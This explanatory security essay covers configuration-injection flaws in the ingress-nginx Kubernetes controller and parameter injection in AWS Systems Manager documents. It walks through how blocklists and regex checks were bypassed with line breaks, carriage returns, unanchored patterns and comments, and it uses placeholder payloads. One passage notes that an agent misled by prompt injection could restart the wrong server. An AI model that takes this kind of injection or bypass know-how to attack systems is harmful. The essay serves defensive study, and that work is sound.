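Git reads its settings from the files where users and tools write them. Some other systems, including ingress-nginx, copy the stored values into a second file with a different syntax, and the program that uses the settings reads only that file. Ingress-nginx is part of Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs on a cluster of machines. It involves no language model, but its users submit declarative objects that resemble an agent's change descriptions. The maintainers screened the values in these objects for more than four years, and their security advisories record how the checks failed.

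### From an Ingress object to an nginx file

An Ingress is a Kubernetes object that defines which web requests go to which application. The ingress-nginx controller turns these objects into a configuration file for the consumer, the web server nginx. In March 2025, more than 40% of Kubernetes clusters used ingress-nginx, according to Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025).

The object's `path` field holds a web path, the part of a web address after the server name. The object can also have annotations, which are named strings that ingress-nginx uses for extra options. Suppose that the web path is `/shop` and that an invented annotation, `label`, has the value `blue`. The controller writes something like this:

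```text
location /shop {
    example_label blue;
}
```

An nginx directive consists of a name, its arguments and a semicolon, and braces enclose a group of directives. If a user changes the annotation to `blue; PLACEHOLDER on`, the file becomes:

```text
location /shop {
    example_label blue; PLACEHOLDER on;
}
```

The value ends its own directive and begins another, which the controller's semicolon completes. This is command injection into nginx's own configuration parser.

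The controller could prevent this by putting the value in quotes and escaping any quotes inside it. nginx would then read `"blue; PLACEHOLDER on"` as a single argument. But quoting doesn't work for every annotation, because some hold several arguments and others hold entire directives.

nginx has no directive for running a program, but ingress-nginx adds modules through which a planted directive can run Lua code. By default, the controller can also read every Secret in the cluster. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in Secrets, and the controller needs some of them for encrypted connections. A user who is only allowed to publish a website could therefore obtain every other team's credentials.

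Whether this counts as a vulnerability depends on who can create Ingress objects. Kubernetes' *FAQ* advises against using ingress-nginx on multi-tenant production clusters, because the project assumes that anyone who can create an Ingress is an administrator. The advisories nevertheless rate the flaws as high severity, and most identify multi-tenant clusters as the most affected. Many companies evidently ran ingress-nginx on such clusters despite the developers' advice.

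### Snippets and a list of forbidden words

The first advisory in the series concerned a feature that worked as intended. A snippet annotation holds raw nginx configuration, and the controller inserts it into the generated file. GitLab's *Using NGINX* explains that snippets cover needs that the standard annotations don't. Cullen's *[Security Advisory] CVE-2021-25742*, written for the Kubernetes Security Response Committee, warns that anyone who can create or update an Ingress can use snippets to obtain all the secrets in the cluster. The attacker doesn't have to break out of a directive, because the annotation's legitimate value is already a set of directives.

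Upgrading alone didn't fix this, because versions 0.49.1 and 1.0.1 added a switch, `allow-snippet-annotations`, which administrators had to turn off. In the discussion under cjcullen's *CVE-2021-25742* (2021), a user asked whether the final fix was really to remove a feature. The developer rikatz replied that a better fix might be hard, since the controller would have to find and drop dangerous actions or sort directives into safe and unsafe ones.

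The maintainers turned snippets off by default in version 1.9.0, about two years later. The change broke the OpenStack package in StarlingX, a cloud platform, because that package used a snippet. StarlingX's developers turned snippets back on as a temporary measure.

Administrators who kept snippets could also screen them. According to Kubernetes' *ConfigMaps*, the setting `annotation-value-word-blocklist` holds words and characters that no annotation may contain, and a single match makes the controller ignore the whole Ingress. The list is empty by default. The suggested list has seven words, such as `load_module`, `location` and `root`, and four characters (`{`, `}`, `'` and `"`). Alibaba Cloud recommended the same setting to customers who hadn't yet installed version 1.2.0, to protect against CVE-2021-25746, another flaw in annotations.

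GitLab, which ships ingress-nginx with its own software, made the suggested list its default. GitLab's *[v6.6.7+] annotation-value-word-blocklist may break existing server-snippet annotations* calls the list "over-zealous", because a legitimate snippet is likely to contain a brace or a quotation mark. In GitLab's *Some ingresses gone 404 upon upgrading to 15.6*, a user describes sites that began returning "not found" pages after an upgrade because their snippets used `location`, a word that is hard to avoid in nginx configuration.

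### Why a shell's list doesn't fit

OpenClaw screens program names for shell metacharacters. The table compares how this screen and the suggested blocklist handle a value that contains a slash, such as a web path.

| Character | Role in an nginx file | OpenClaw's screen | Suggested blocklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semicolon | Ends a directive | Rejects | Accepts |
| Braces | Open and close a block | Accepts | Rejects |
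| Hash sign | Starts a comment | Accepts | Accepts |
| Line break | Separates words and ends a comment | Rejects | Accepts |
| Quotation marks | Enclose an argument | Rejects | Rejects |
| Dollar sign | Inserts a variable | Rejects | Accepts |
| Ampersand, angle brackets, backtick | None | Rejects | Accepts |

OpenClaw's screen accepts braces, which let a value leave its block. It also rejects characters that honest users need. For example, the `rewrite-target` annotation changes a web address before nginx passes the request on, and a normal value such as `/$1` contains a dollar sign. Web addresses also often contain ampersands.

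The suggested blocklist fits nginx better, but it allows `blue; PLACEHOLDER on` unless the injected directive's name is one of the seven words. The list probably omits the semicolon because every snippet contains one. This makes it a poor screen for ordinary annotations, most of which don't need a semicolon.

### Web paths and the line break

Administrators could switch off snippets, but almost every Ingress needs a web path. In April 2022, Cullen (2022), in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2021-25745*, reported that a user could point the `path` field at the file holding the controller's credentials. The controller writes this value after the word `location`, so a value containing braces can close the `location` block and add other blocks.

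Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw. For administrators who couldn't upgrade, Cullen recommended a policy that limited web paths to "known safe characters", but he offered the suggested blocklist as one source for the rules. An administrator who copied that list would have blocked the listed characters instead of allowing only safe ones.

Seven weeks later, the new check had failed. A user could get past it with a line break, according to Cullen (2022), in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2021-25748*, and obtain the same credentials. The advisory doesn't explain why the line break worked, but there is a common mistake that has this effect. In many pattern languages, a dot stands for any character except a line break. A check that searches for a forbidden name, then anything, then a semicolon behaves like this:

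```text
Pattern:     PLACEHOLDER.*;

Value A:     PLACEHOLDER on;        matches, so the check rejects it

Value B:     PLACEHOLDER
             on;                    doesn't match, so the check accepts it
```

nginx treats the line break as a space and reads the same directive in both cases. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.2.1.

Another protection in version 1.2.0 did stop the line-break attack. Security Boulevard's *New vulnerabilities in Kubernetes NGINX ingress controller* (2022) explains that the controller and nginx normally share one file system, so nginx can read the controller's credentials. The maintainers offered a variant that runs nginx in a chroot, which restricts a program to one part of the file system. Cullen lists this variant as unaffected by CVE-2021-25748. The protection worked because it didn't depend on recognising the value. Security Boulevard calls it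 a partial solution because the maintainers aimed to separate the two programs completely.

*Ingress-nginx Path Type changes* (Strong, 2023) announced in May 2023 an optional check that lists the characters permitted in a web path instead of the forbidden ones. It accepts only letters, digits and a few marks such as the slash and hyphen, so it rejects line breaks. The check applies to the path types `Exact` and `Prefix`, but not to a third type, `ImplementationSpecific`. Kubernetes advises administrators to write their own rules about who may use that third type. Without such a rule, an attacker can avoid the check by choosing it.

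The check also affected honest users. One pointed out that the project's own examples for rewriting addresses still used `Prefix` and asked whether the maintainers planned an alternative. The check is now on by default.

### A pattern for each annotation

In October 2023, Cullen (2023), in *[Ingress-nginx Security Advisory] CVE-2023-5043*, reported another snippet vulnerability, which let an attacker inject commands through the `configuration-snippet` annotation and obtain the controller's credentials. A second advisory from the same day, which Openwall (2023) archived, covers CVE-2023-5044. With that vulnerability, an attacker could run commands even in the chroot variant but couldn't extract the credentials.

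Version 1.9.0 addressed both flaws by adding a check that administrators had to turn on with the option `--enable-annotation-validation`. According to Cullen, in *[kubernetes] CVE-2023-5043*, the option enforces "restrictions on the contents" of annotations. The controller compares each value with a pattern for that annotation. To give hypothetical examples, an on-off annotation might accept only `true` and `false`, a timeout only digits, and a redirect only the characters found in web addresses.

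Such patterns can rule out injection entirely for the simplest annotations, because a value made only of digits cannot end a directive, however nginx treats line breaks, comments or braces. The maintainers could also allow a dollar sign in `rewrite-target` and forbid it in a timeout. The word blocklist, by contrast, applied one rule to every annotation, so it was too strict or too loose for most of them. If a pattern is wrong, the maintainers can correct it without breaking other annotations.

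No pattern can make snippets safe, because a snippet may legitimately contain any directive, so ingress-nginx restricts which annotations a user can set, much as a path denylist does. The `annotations-risk-level` setting rejects annotations rated above the administrator's risk limit. The default limit is "High", which excludes annotations rated "Critical".

Turning on the new checks could interrupt existing websites. Giant Swarm, a company that manages Kubernetes clusters, enabled both the annotation patterns and the web path check in its own package. Its *ingress-nginx-app release v3.2.0* tells customers to look for invalid values before installing it. The annotation patterns applied to existing objects as well as new ones, so an old value could stop working. The web path check was less disruptive because it applied only to new and updated objects, but it left any malicious web path already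 in the cluster untouched. Other projects had to enable both checks by hand, as in OpenDev's *Merge "Mitigate CVE-2022-4886 and CVE-2023-5044"*.

### The carriage return

In August 2024, Ingram (2024), in *[Ingress-nginx Security Advisory] CVE-2024-7646*, reported that users could bypass the annotation patterns and again obtain the controller's credentials. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8. AhnLab's *Ingress Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-7646)* lists 1.11.2 and 1.10.4 as the fixed versions.

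According to the security company ARMO, the carriage return was the character that passed the screening. Windows text files end each line with a carriage return and a line feed, while Unix files use only the line feed. A developer used to Unix may therefore check only for the line feed, but nginx treats both characters as white space.

ARMO's example isn't convincing because it puts the carriage return in a snippet. Someone who can write snippets can already add any directive and doesn't need a bypass. The flaw is more serious in an ordinary annotation, where the pattern is the main protection.

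A list of permitted characters can also let in a line break by accident. To allow spaces between words, a developer may use the symbol that many pattern languages have for "any white space", but this symbol also matches tabs, line feeds and carriage returns. If an annotation needs spaces, the pattern should include the space character itself.

### When the test became the way in

On 24 March 2025, the maintainers released versions 1.12.1 and 1.11.5 to fix five flaws. Four concerned how ingress-nginx handled particular values, and NCSC Ireland classes them as improper input validation. An attacker could exploit these four directly only with permission to create an Ingress.

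The fifth, CVE-2025-1974, removed that requirement and has a score of 9.8. It was in the validating admission controller, the part of ingress-nginx that checks an Ingress before Kubernetes stores it. Normally, the central Kubernetes server confirms that the user may create an Ingress before it sends the object to the admission controller. But any program on the cluster's internal network could send an object straight to the admission controller, bypassing the permission check. The Kubernetes project notes that this network is often open to everything in a company's private cloud, or even to anyone on its office network.

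By the usual account, the admission controller built a trial configuration from the submitted object and had nginx test it. During the test, nginx checks the syntax but also opens files and loads modules named in the configuration, so a planted directive could run code even if Kubernetes never accepted the object. The attacker needed an injection flaw to plant the directive, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Kubernetes Ingress-nginx* lists three of the other four flaws as suitable.

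The test was a sound idea, because checking a configuration with the program that will use it avoids a mismatch between two parsers, as it did in NVIDIA's NemoClaw. But that program then processes the attacker's text before anyone has approved it. The process that runs the test should therefore have no valuable credentials or network access, and it should accept requests only from the intended sender. The ingress-nginx test ran with access to credentials for the whole cluster, so NCSC Ireland classes CVE-2025-1974 as a failure of isolation.

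Kubernetes advised administrators who couldn't upgrade to switch off the admission controller. Because the controller checks for incorrect configurations, Kubernetes asked them to switch it back on after upgrading.

By the usual account, the maintainers removed the nginx test from the admission controller in the fixed versions and kept the one that runs before nginx loads a new configuration file. A malicious directive could still do harm in that later test, but the attacker would first need permission to create an Ingress. However, the change gives users less warning of honest mistakes. Kubernetes can now store an Ingress that produces an invalid file, and the controller may then be unable to load anyone's changes until somebody corrects that Ingress.

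### The flaws of 2026

Injection flaws continued to appear in early 2026. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026020407* (2026) lists four vulnerabilities from early February, including those described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-1580* (2026) and *CVE-2026-24512* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15566* (2026) followed on 6 February. Kubernetes also published Kubernetes' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2026-3288* and Kubernetes' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2026-4342*. In all five cases below, an attacker could inject nginx configuration and run code with the controller's access.

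| Flaw | Where the attacker puts the text | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-1580 | `auth-method` annotation | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-24512 | Web path | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-15566 | `auth-proxy-set-headers` annotation | Not yet rated on 6 February |
| CVE-2026-3288 | `rewrite-target` annotation | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-4342 | A combination of annotations | 8.8 |

The web path was open to injection again almost four years after the original fix. An administrator could easily have missed this, because the title of the CVE-2026-24512 record mentions `auth-method` and the web path appears only in the description.

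The flaw in `auth-method` is surprising, because the annotation holds the method of a web request, such as GET or POST, and there are only a few of these. The record doesn't explain what went wrong. One possibility is a pattern that searches for a permitted word anywhere in the value:

```text
Pattern            Value                        Result
GET|POST           GET; PLACEHOLDER on          accepts
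^(GET|POST)$       GET; PLACEHOLDER on          rejects
```

The symbols `^` and `$` mark the beginning and end of the text, so the stricter pattern has to match the whole value. For a setting with so few legitimate values, checking the value against a list would be simpler and harder to get wrong.

CVE-2026-4342, which CVELogic's *ingress-nginx comment-based nginx configuration injection* (2026) dates to 19 March, shows a limit of checking annotations one at a time. The advisory gives no details beyond the use of comments and a combination of annotations, but an invented example shows how comments can make two values interact. Suppose that one annotation has the value `red #` and another has the value `blue`:

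```text
first_label red #;
second_label blue;
```

The hash sign turns the rest of its line into a comment, including the semicolon that should have ended the directive. nginx continues to the next line and reads `first_label red second_label blue;` as one directive. The first value has changed how nginx interprets the second, and no check on `blue` alone could detect the problem because `blue` is harmless. A stricter pattern could forbid the hash sign. Alternatively, the controller could parse the generated file and confirm that it contains exactly the intended directives, each with the expected number of arguments. The parser would have to avoid opening files or loading modules, or the check would recreate the risk in CVE-2025-1974.

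### Retirement

By then the project was about to close. In November 2025, Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) announced that best-effort maintenance would continue until March 2026, after which there would be no more releases or security fixes. The stated reason was the safety and security of the wider Kubernetes community's software. In January, Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) added that the project had badly needed contributors and maintainers despite years of public warnings, even though about half of cloud native environments relied on it.

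The shortage of maintainers matters because each annotation needs its own screening pattern, and somebody has to review that pattern whenever the generated file changes. The project couldn't easily keep values out of the text altogether, because nginx takes its configuration as a text file.

Traefik Labs' *Traefik becomes the de facto standard for Kubernetes networking* (2026), a press release from a competitor, confirms that the retirement took place in March. Existing installations continue to work, but the project will not fix any injection flaws that researchers find from now on. In *Update on the Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Application Routing add-on and Ingress-NGINX* (2025), Microsoft promised critical security patches for its own ingress-nginx add-on through November 2026, so users of that add-on have longer to move. Kubernetes recommends moving to Gateway API, its replacement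 for Ingress, or to another controller.

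## AWS Systems Manager and values passed as data

The ingress-nginx controller had to write users' values into a text file because nginx accepts its configuration only in that form. A shell script can have a value written into its text, or it can read the value from an environment variable, which keeps the value out of the text. Systems Manager, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool for administering servers, supports both methods. Its callers fill in named fields of a command that somebody else wrote, so they are in much the same position as an agent with a typed operation, although the tool doesn't need a language model.

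### Documents and their parameters

An administrator writes a Systems Manager document, a reusable script with named parameters, and a caller supplies the values. According to AWS's *Amazon SSM Agent* (2025), a program called SSM Agent runs on each server and carries out the document's steps. AWS also notes that the agent runs as root on Linux and macOS. An injected command would therefore normally run with full administrator rights.

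Here is a simplified document:

```yaml
parameters:
  Message:
    type: String
mainSteps:
  - action: aws:runShellScript
    inputs:
      runCommand:
        - echo {{Message}}
```

AWS also supplies a ready-made document that accepts any command as its parameter. To restrict callers, AWS suggests that administrators write their own documents and use IAM, its permission system, to control who may run each one.

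### Pasting a value into the script

By default, the agent replaces `{{Message}}` with the caller's value and gives the resulting text to the shell. pkg.go.dev's *parameters* (2024), which documents this part of the agent's source code, explains that the agent replaces all parameters in one pass. If a value contains another parameter's name in double braces, the agent leaves it alone. But the agent's replacement function doesn't escape shell metacharacters:

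```text
Value                  Line that the shell runs
hello                  echo hello
hello; PLACEHOLDER     echo hello; PLACEHOLDER
```

The semicolon starts a second command, as it did in OpenClaw's `cliPath`.

Quotes around `{{Message}}` would make the semicolon ordinary text, but the value can contain a matching quote that closes them. Inside double quotes, a shell also runs commands in `$(...)` or backticks. An author who pastes values into a script therefore has to restrict the values as well as quote them.

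### Fixed choices and length limits

The strictest restriction is `allowedValues`, which lists the only values a parameter accepts. According to AWS's *Data elements and parameters*, a run doesn't start if the caller supplies anything else. The document's author can check every permitted value in advance, so command injection through this parameter is impossible unless the list contains a dangerous string.

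A document can also use a parameter with fixed choices without inserting its value into a command. In an example from AWS's *Schemas, features, and examples*, the parameter `action` accepts "Install" or "Uninstall". Each step runs a constant shell command and has a precondition that compares the parameter with one of those words, so the caller's value only determines which command runs.

Fixed choices don't suit a message or a file name. For these, an author can limit the length with `minChars` and `maxChars`, but this is weak protection against injection. A semicolon and a short command fit in a dozen characters, and one AWS sample allows 4,096 characters for a directory.

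### A pattern that is tight enough

The `allowedPattern` field holds a regular expression, a compact description of the permitted text. AWS gives this one for the identifier of a server:

```text
^i-(?:[a-f0-9]{8}|[a-f0-9]{17})$
```

The `^` and `$` anchors require the whole value to be `i-` followed by either 8 or 17 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. A value such as `i-1234abcd` passes, but any value that starts with a hyphen or contains a space, a quote or a semicolon fails.

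Systems Manager checks a value against the pattern twice, first with Java's regular expression library when the caller submits the request and then with Go's on the server. In Java, `$` can match just before a line break at the end of the text, but in Go it normally matches only at the very end, so the check on the server could catch a trailing line break that the first check let through.

### Patterns that only look tight

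In a sample document that displays a log file, AWS pastes the file path into the command `tail -f` and runs it with administrator rights. The pattern is:

```text
^[a-zA-Z0-9-_/]+(.log)$
```

It has both anchors, and it seems to allow only simple file paths that end in `.log`. But a dot in a regular expression stands for almost any character, so the value only has to end in "log" with some character before it. If a shell reads the line, that character can be syntax:

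| Value | What the shell does |
| --- | --- |
| `/var/log/app.log` | Displays the log file |
| `/srv/notes;log` | Displays `/srv/notes`, then tries to run a program called `log` |
| `/srv/notes$log` | Replaces `$log` with the variable's value, usually nothing, and displays `/srv/notes` |

The last value gets around the rule about log files. Replacing the dot with `\.` fixes the pattern, though in a JSON document the author has to write `\\.`, because JSON treats a single backslash as the start of an escape sequence. The value could still start with a hyphen unless the pattern also required a slash at the beginning.

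Another sample, from a blog post by AWS, accepts an entire command. It is meant to permit `ls`, which lists files, and three programs that display log files:

```text
^(ls(\s[\s\w\/-]+)?)|((cat |less |tail -f )([\s\w\/-]+\.log))$
```

The vertical bar in the middle divides the pattern into two alternatives, and each has only one anchor. The left alternative has to start at the beginning of the value but can end anywhere, and the right one can start anywhere. AWS's documentation doesn't specify whether a pattern has to match the whole value or only part of it, and the result for `ls; PLACEHOLDER` depends on this:

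| Value | If part of the value may match | If the whole value must match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `ls /var/log` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `ls; PLACEHOLDER` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `ls`, a line break, `PLACEHOLDER` | Accepts | Accepts |

The value with the line break passes either way, because `\s` stands for any white space. A shell would treat it as two commands. The author can fix both mistakes by grouping the alternatives between the anchors and using an ordinary space:

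```text
^(?:ls(?: [\w/-]+)?|(?:cat|less|tail -f) [\w/-]+\.log)$
```

Even this version allows too much if the caller has an interactive session. `less` lets its user start a shell command with a keystroke unless its secure mode is on, so the author would also have to remove `less` from the list. The sample does at least run without administrator rights.

One AWS sample document checks a time limit with a pattern that has no anchors. If the pattern must match the whole value, it accepts only the numbers from 1 to 28,800 (eight hours in seconds), but the parameter's description gives a maximum of 172,800 seconds (48 hours). If a partial match is enough, the pattern accepts that maximum, but also any text that contains a digit from 1 to 9. The pattern is wrong either way, and was probably written for an earlier maximum. The document passes the value to a timeout field, not a shell, so invalid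 text would probably cause an error rather than inject a command.

### Delivering the value in an environment variable

On 5 August 2025, AWS announced a way to keep parameter values out of a script's text (*Systems Manager Run Command now supports interpolating parameters into environment variables*, 2025). When a parameter's `interpolationType` is set to `ENV_VAR`, SSM Agent stores its value in an environment variable named `SSM_` followed by the parameter's name. A script would read a parameter named `Message` as `$SSM_Message`. The feature requires document schema 2.2 and SSM Agent version 3.3.2746.0 or later.

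A shell treats a semicolon inside a variable's value as ordinary text because it finds the ends of commands before it inserts the values of variables. Argument lists give similar protection when one program starts another without a shell.

The caller can't choose the variable's name, as Flowise's users could, because the author and the `SSM_` prefix determine it.

A script in another language can read the variable too. AWS shows a Python program that fetches the value from its environment and parses it as JSON. The value never becomes part of the Python source code, so it can't change the program's syntax either.

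### Older agents and the fallback

Agents before version 3.3.2746.0 ignore `interpolationType` and paste the value into the script as before. A document that uses `{{Message}}` can therefore be safe on an updated server and open to injection on the one next to it. A script that reads only `$SSM_Message` has a different problem, because an old agent doesn't create the variable. AWS suggests this fallback:

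```sh
if [ -z "${SSM_Message+x}" ]; then
  export SSM_Message="{{Message}}"
fi
```

If the variable doesn't exist, the script creates it from the pasted value. AWS pairs this code with the pattern `^[^"]*$`, which forbids double quotes so that a value can't close the quotes around it. But the pattern allows dollar signs and parentheses. If the value is `$(PLACEHOLDER)`, an old agent produces the following line, and the shell runs PLACEHOLDER before it sets the variable:

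```sh
export SSM_Message="$(PLACEHOLDER)"
```

AWS's blog post on the feature has the same fallback with a stricter pattern, which permits only letters, digits, spaces, underscores, hyphens and dots. A document that uses the looser pattern from the documentation looks protected but isn't on old servers.

A script can avoid the problem by stopping with an error when the variable is missing. It then needs no double braces, so an old agent can't paste the value into the script. This fails closed, but the script won't run on servers with old agents until somebody updates them. Leaving out both the fallback and the error is risky. For example, a script that deletes the folder `/srv/sites/$SSM_site` would try to delete all of `/srv/sites/` if the variable were empty.

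### Variables without quotes

A shell doesn't look for new commands in a variable's value, but it still splits the value at spaces and expands wildcards if the script's author leaves out the quotes. The table compares the three ways of using a parameter as an argument:

| Value | Pasted without quotes | `$SSM_Message` | `"$SSM_Message"` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `hello; PLACEHOLDER` | Two commands | Two arguments | One argument |
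| `*` | Names of files | Names of files | An asterisk |
| `-PLACEHOLDER` | An option | An option | An option |

An unquoted asterisk only makes `echo` list files, but it could make a command that deletes files empty the directory. AWS's *Troubleshooting parameter handling issues* labels the unquoted form incorrect, yet AWS's fallback sample ends with an unquoted `echo $SSM_Message`.

Quotes don't prevent argument injection. The troubleshooting page suggests the pattern `^[a-zA-Z0-9_-]+$`, which is anchored and excludes every shell metacharacter but still accepts `-aR`, the value from MITRE's example. The author therefore also needs one of MITRE's remedies, such as a bare `--` before the variable.

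### When the script runs the value

AWS warns that environment variables can't protect a script that deliberately evaluates a value as code. For example, the shell command `eval` runs text as a new line of script, so `eval "$SSM_userInput"` runs whatever the caller sent.

A script can easily evaluate a value as code by accident. The example of escaping in AWS's troubleshooting page stores a database command as text in a variable, with escaped quotes around the user name and password. If the script later runs this text with `eval`, the shell executes any `$(PLACEHOLDER)` in those values as a command, despite the quotes. Without `eval`, the quotes become part of the user name and the login fails. Calling the database program directly, with each variable quoted as a separate argument, is simpler and safer.

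Some parameters hold commands by design. In another AWS example, the parameter `commands` takes its default from Parameter Store, the Systems Manager service for stored values, and the document uses that value as its script. AWS sets `ENV_VAR` on this parameter too, but the value is meant to be run. Anyone who can edit the stored value can change what later runs do without editing the document, so a configuration-change tool should treat it as a setting that holds commands.

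### A valid value for the wrong target

Suppose a document restarts the server whose identifier the caller supplies. The tight pattern accepts the identifiers of both a test server and the company's payment server, and an environment variable passes either one to the script unchanged. If the caller makes a mistake, or is an agent misled by a prompt injection, the script can restart the wrong server without any injected syntax.

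A document can list the permitted servers in `allowedValues` if there are only a few. Otherwise, the script or the permission system has to check whether the caller may act on the requested server. An IAM rule that lets a caller run the restart document isn't enough on its own, because the caller could still enter any server's identifier.

Environment variables also expose values to more programs, because every program that the script starts normally inherits them, even if it doesn't need them. AWS's troubleshooting page suggests printing all variables that begin with `SSM_` as a test. If a parameter held a password, this would put the password into the command's output.

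### Comparing the work for the author

AWS presents environment variables as a way to avoid regular expressions, which it describes as hard to create, maintain and debug. The flawed samples in its own documentation support that. But the newer method moves some of the work elsewhere:

| Method | What the author writes | What needs attention later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed choices | Every permitted value | New choices |
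| Pattern and pasted text | A pattern that excludes any syntax the script could act on | Any change to the script around the value |
| Environment variable | One extra field, and quotes wherever the script uses the variable | Old agents and uses without quotes |

For a free-text message, the environment variable is the better choice. A pattern strict enough to make text safe to paste into a command would have to forbid apostrophes and dollar signs, which people use in ordinary sentences. For a choice between "Install" and "Uninstall", a list of allowed values is simpler and works on every agent.

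AWS combined the methods in AWS-RunPatchBaseline, its document for installing operating system updates. The old version pasted six parameters into a line of Python code. The new version reads four of them from environment variables and still pastes the other two, the operation and the restart option, probably because both have only a few permitted values. The published excerpt illustrates the approach, but its shell and Python code contain syntax errors that need fixing before use.

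Authors also have to convert their existing documents. AWS provides a prompt for its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to rewrite them. Someone still has to check the rewritten documents, because missing quotes won't cause an error until a value contains a space or a wildcard.

AWS notes that a document without double braces doesn't need an `allowedPattern`, but recommends using one with `ENV_VAR`. The pattern is still necessary if the document must run on old agents with the fallback, or if the script copies the value into text that another interpreter will parse, such as a database query. It is also useful when only certain values make sense, such as a port number or a file path that must stay in one folder. In these cases, the script can repeat the check just before using the value, which makes it easier to keep the pattern consistent with the command it protects.
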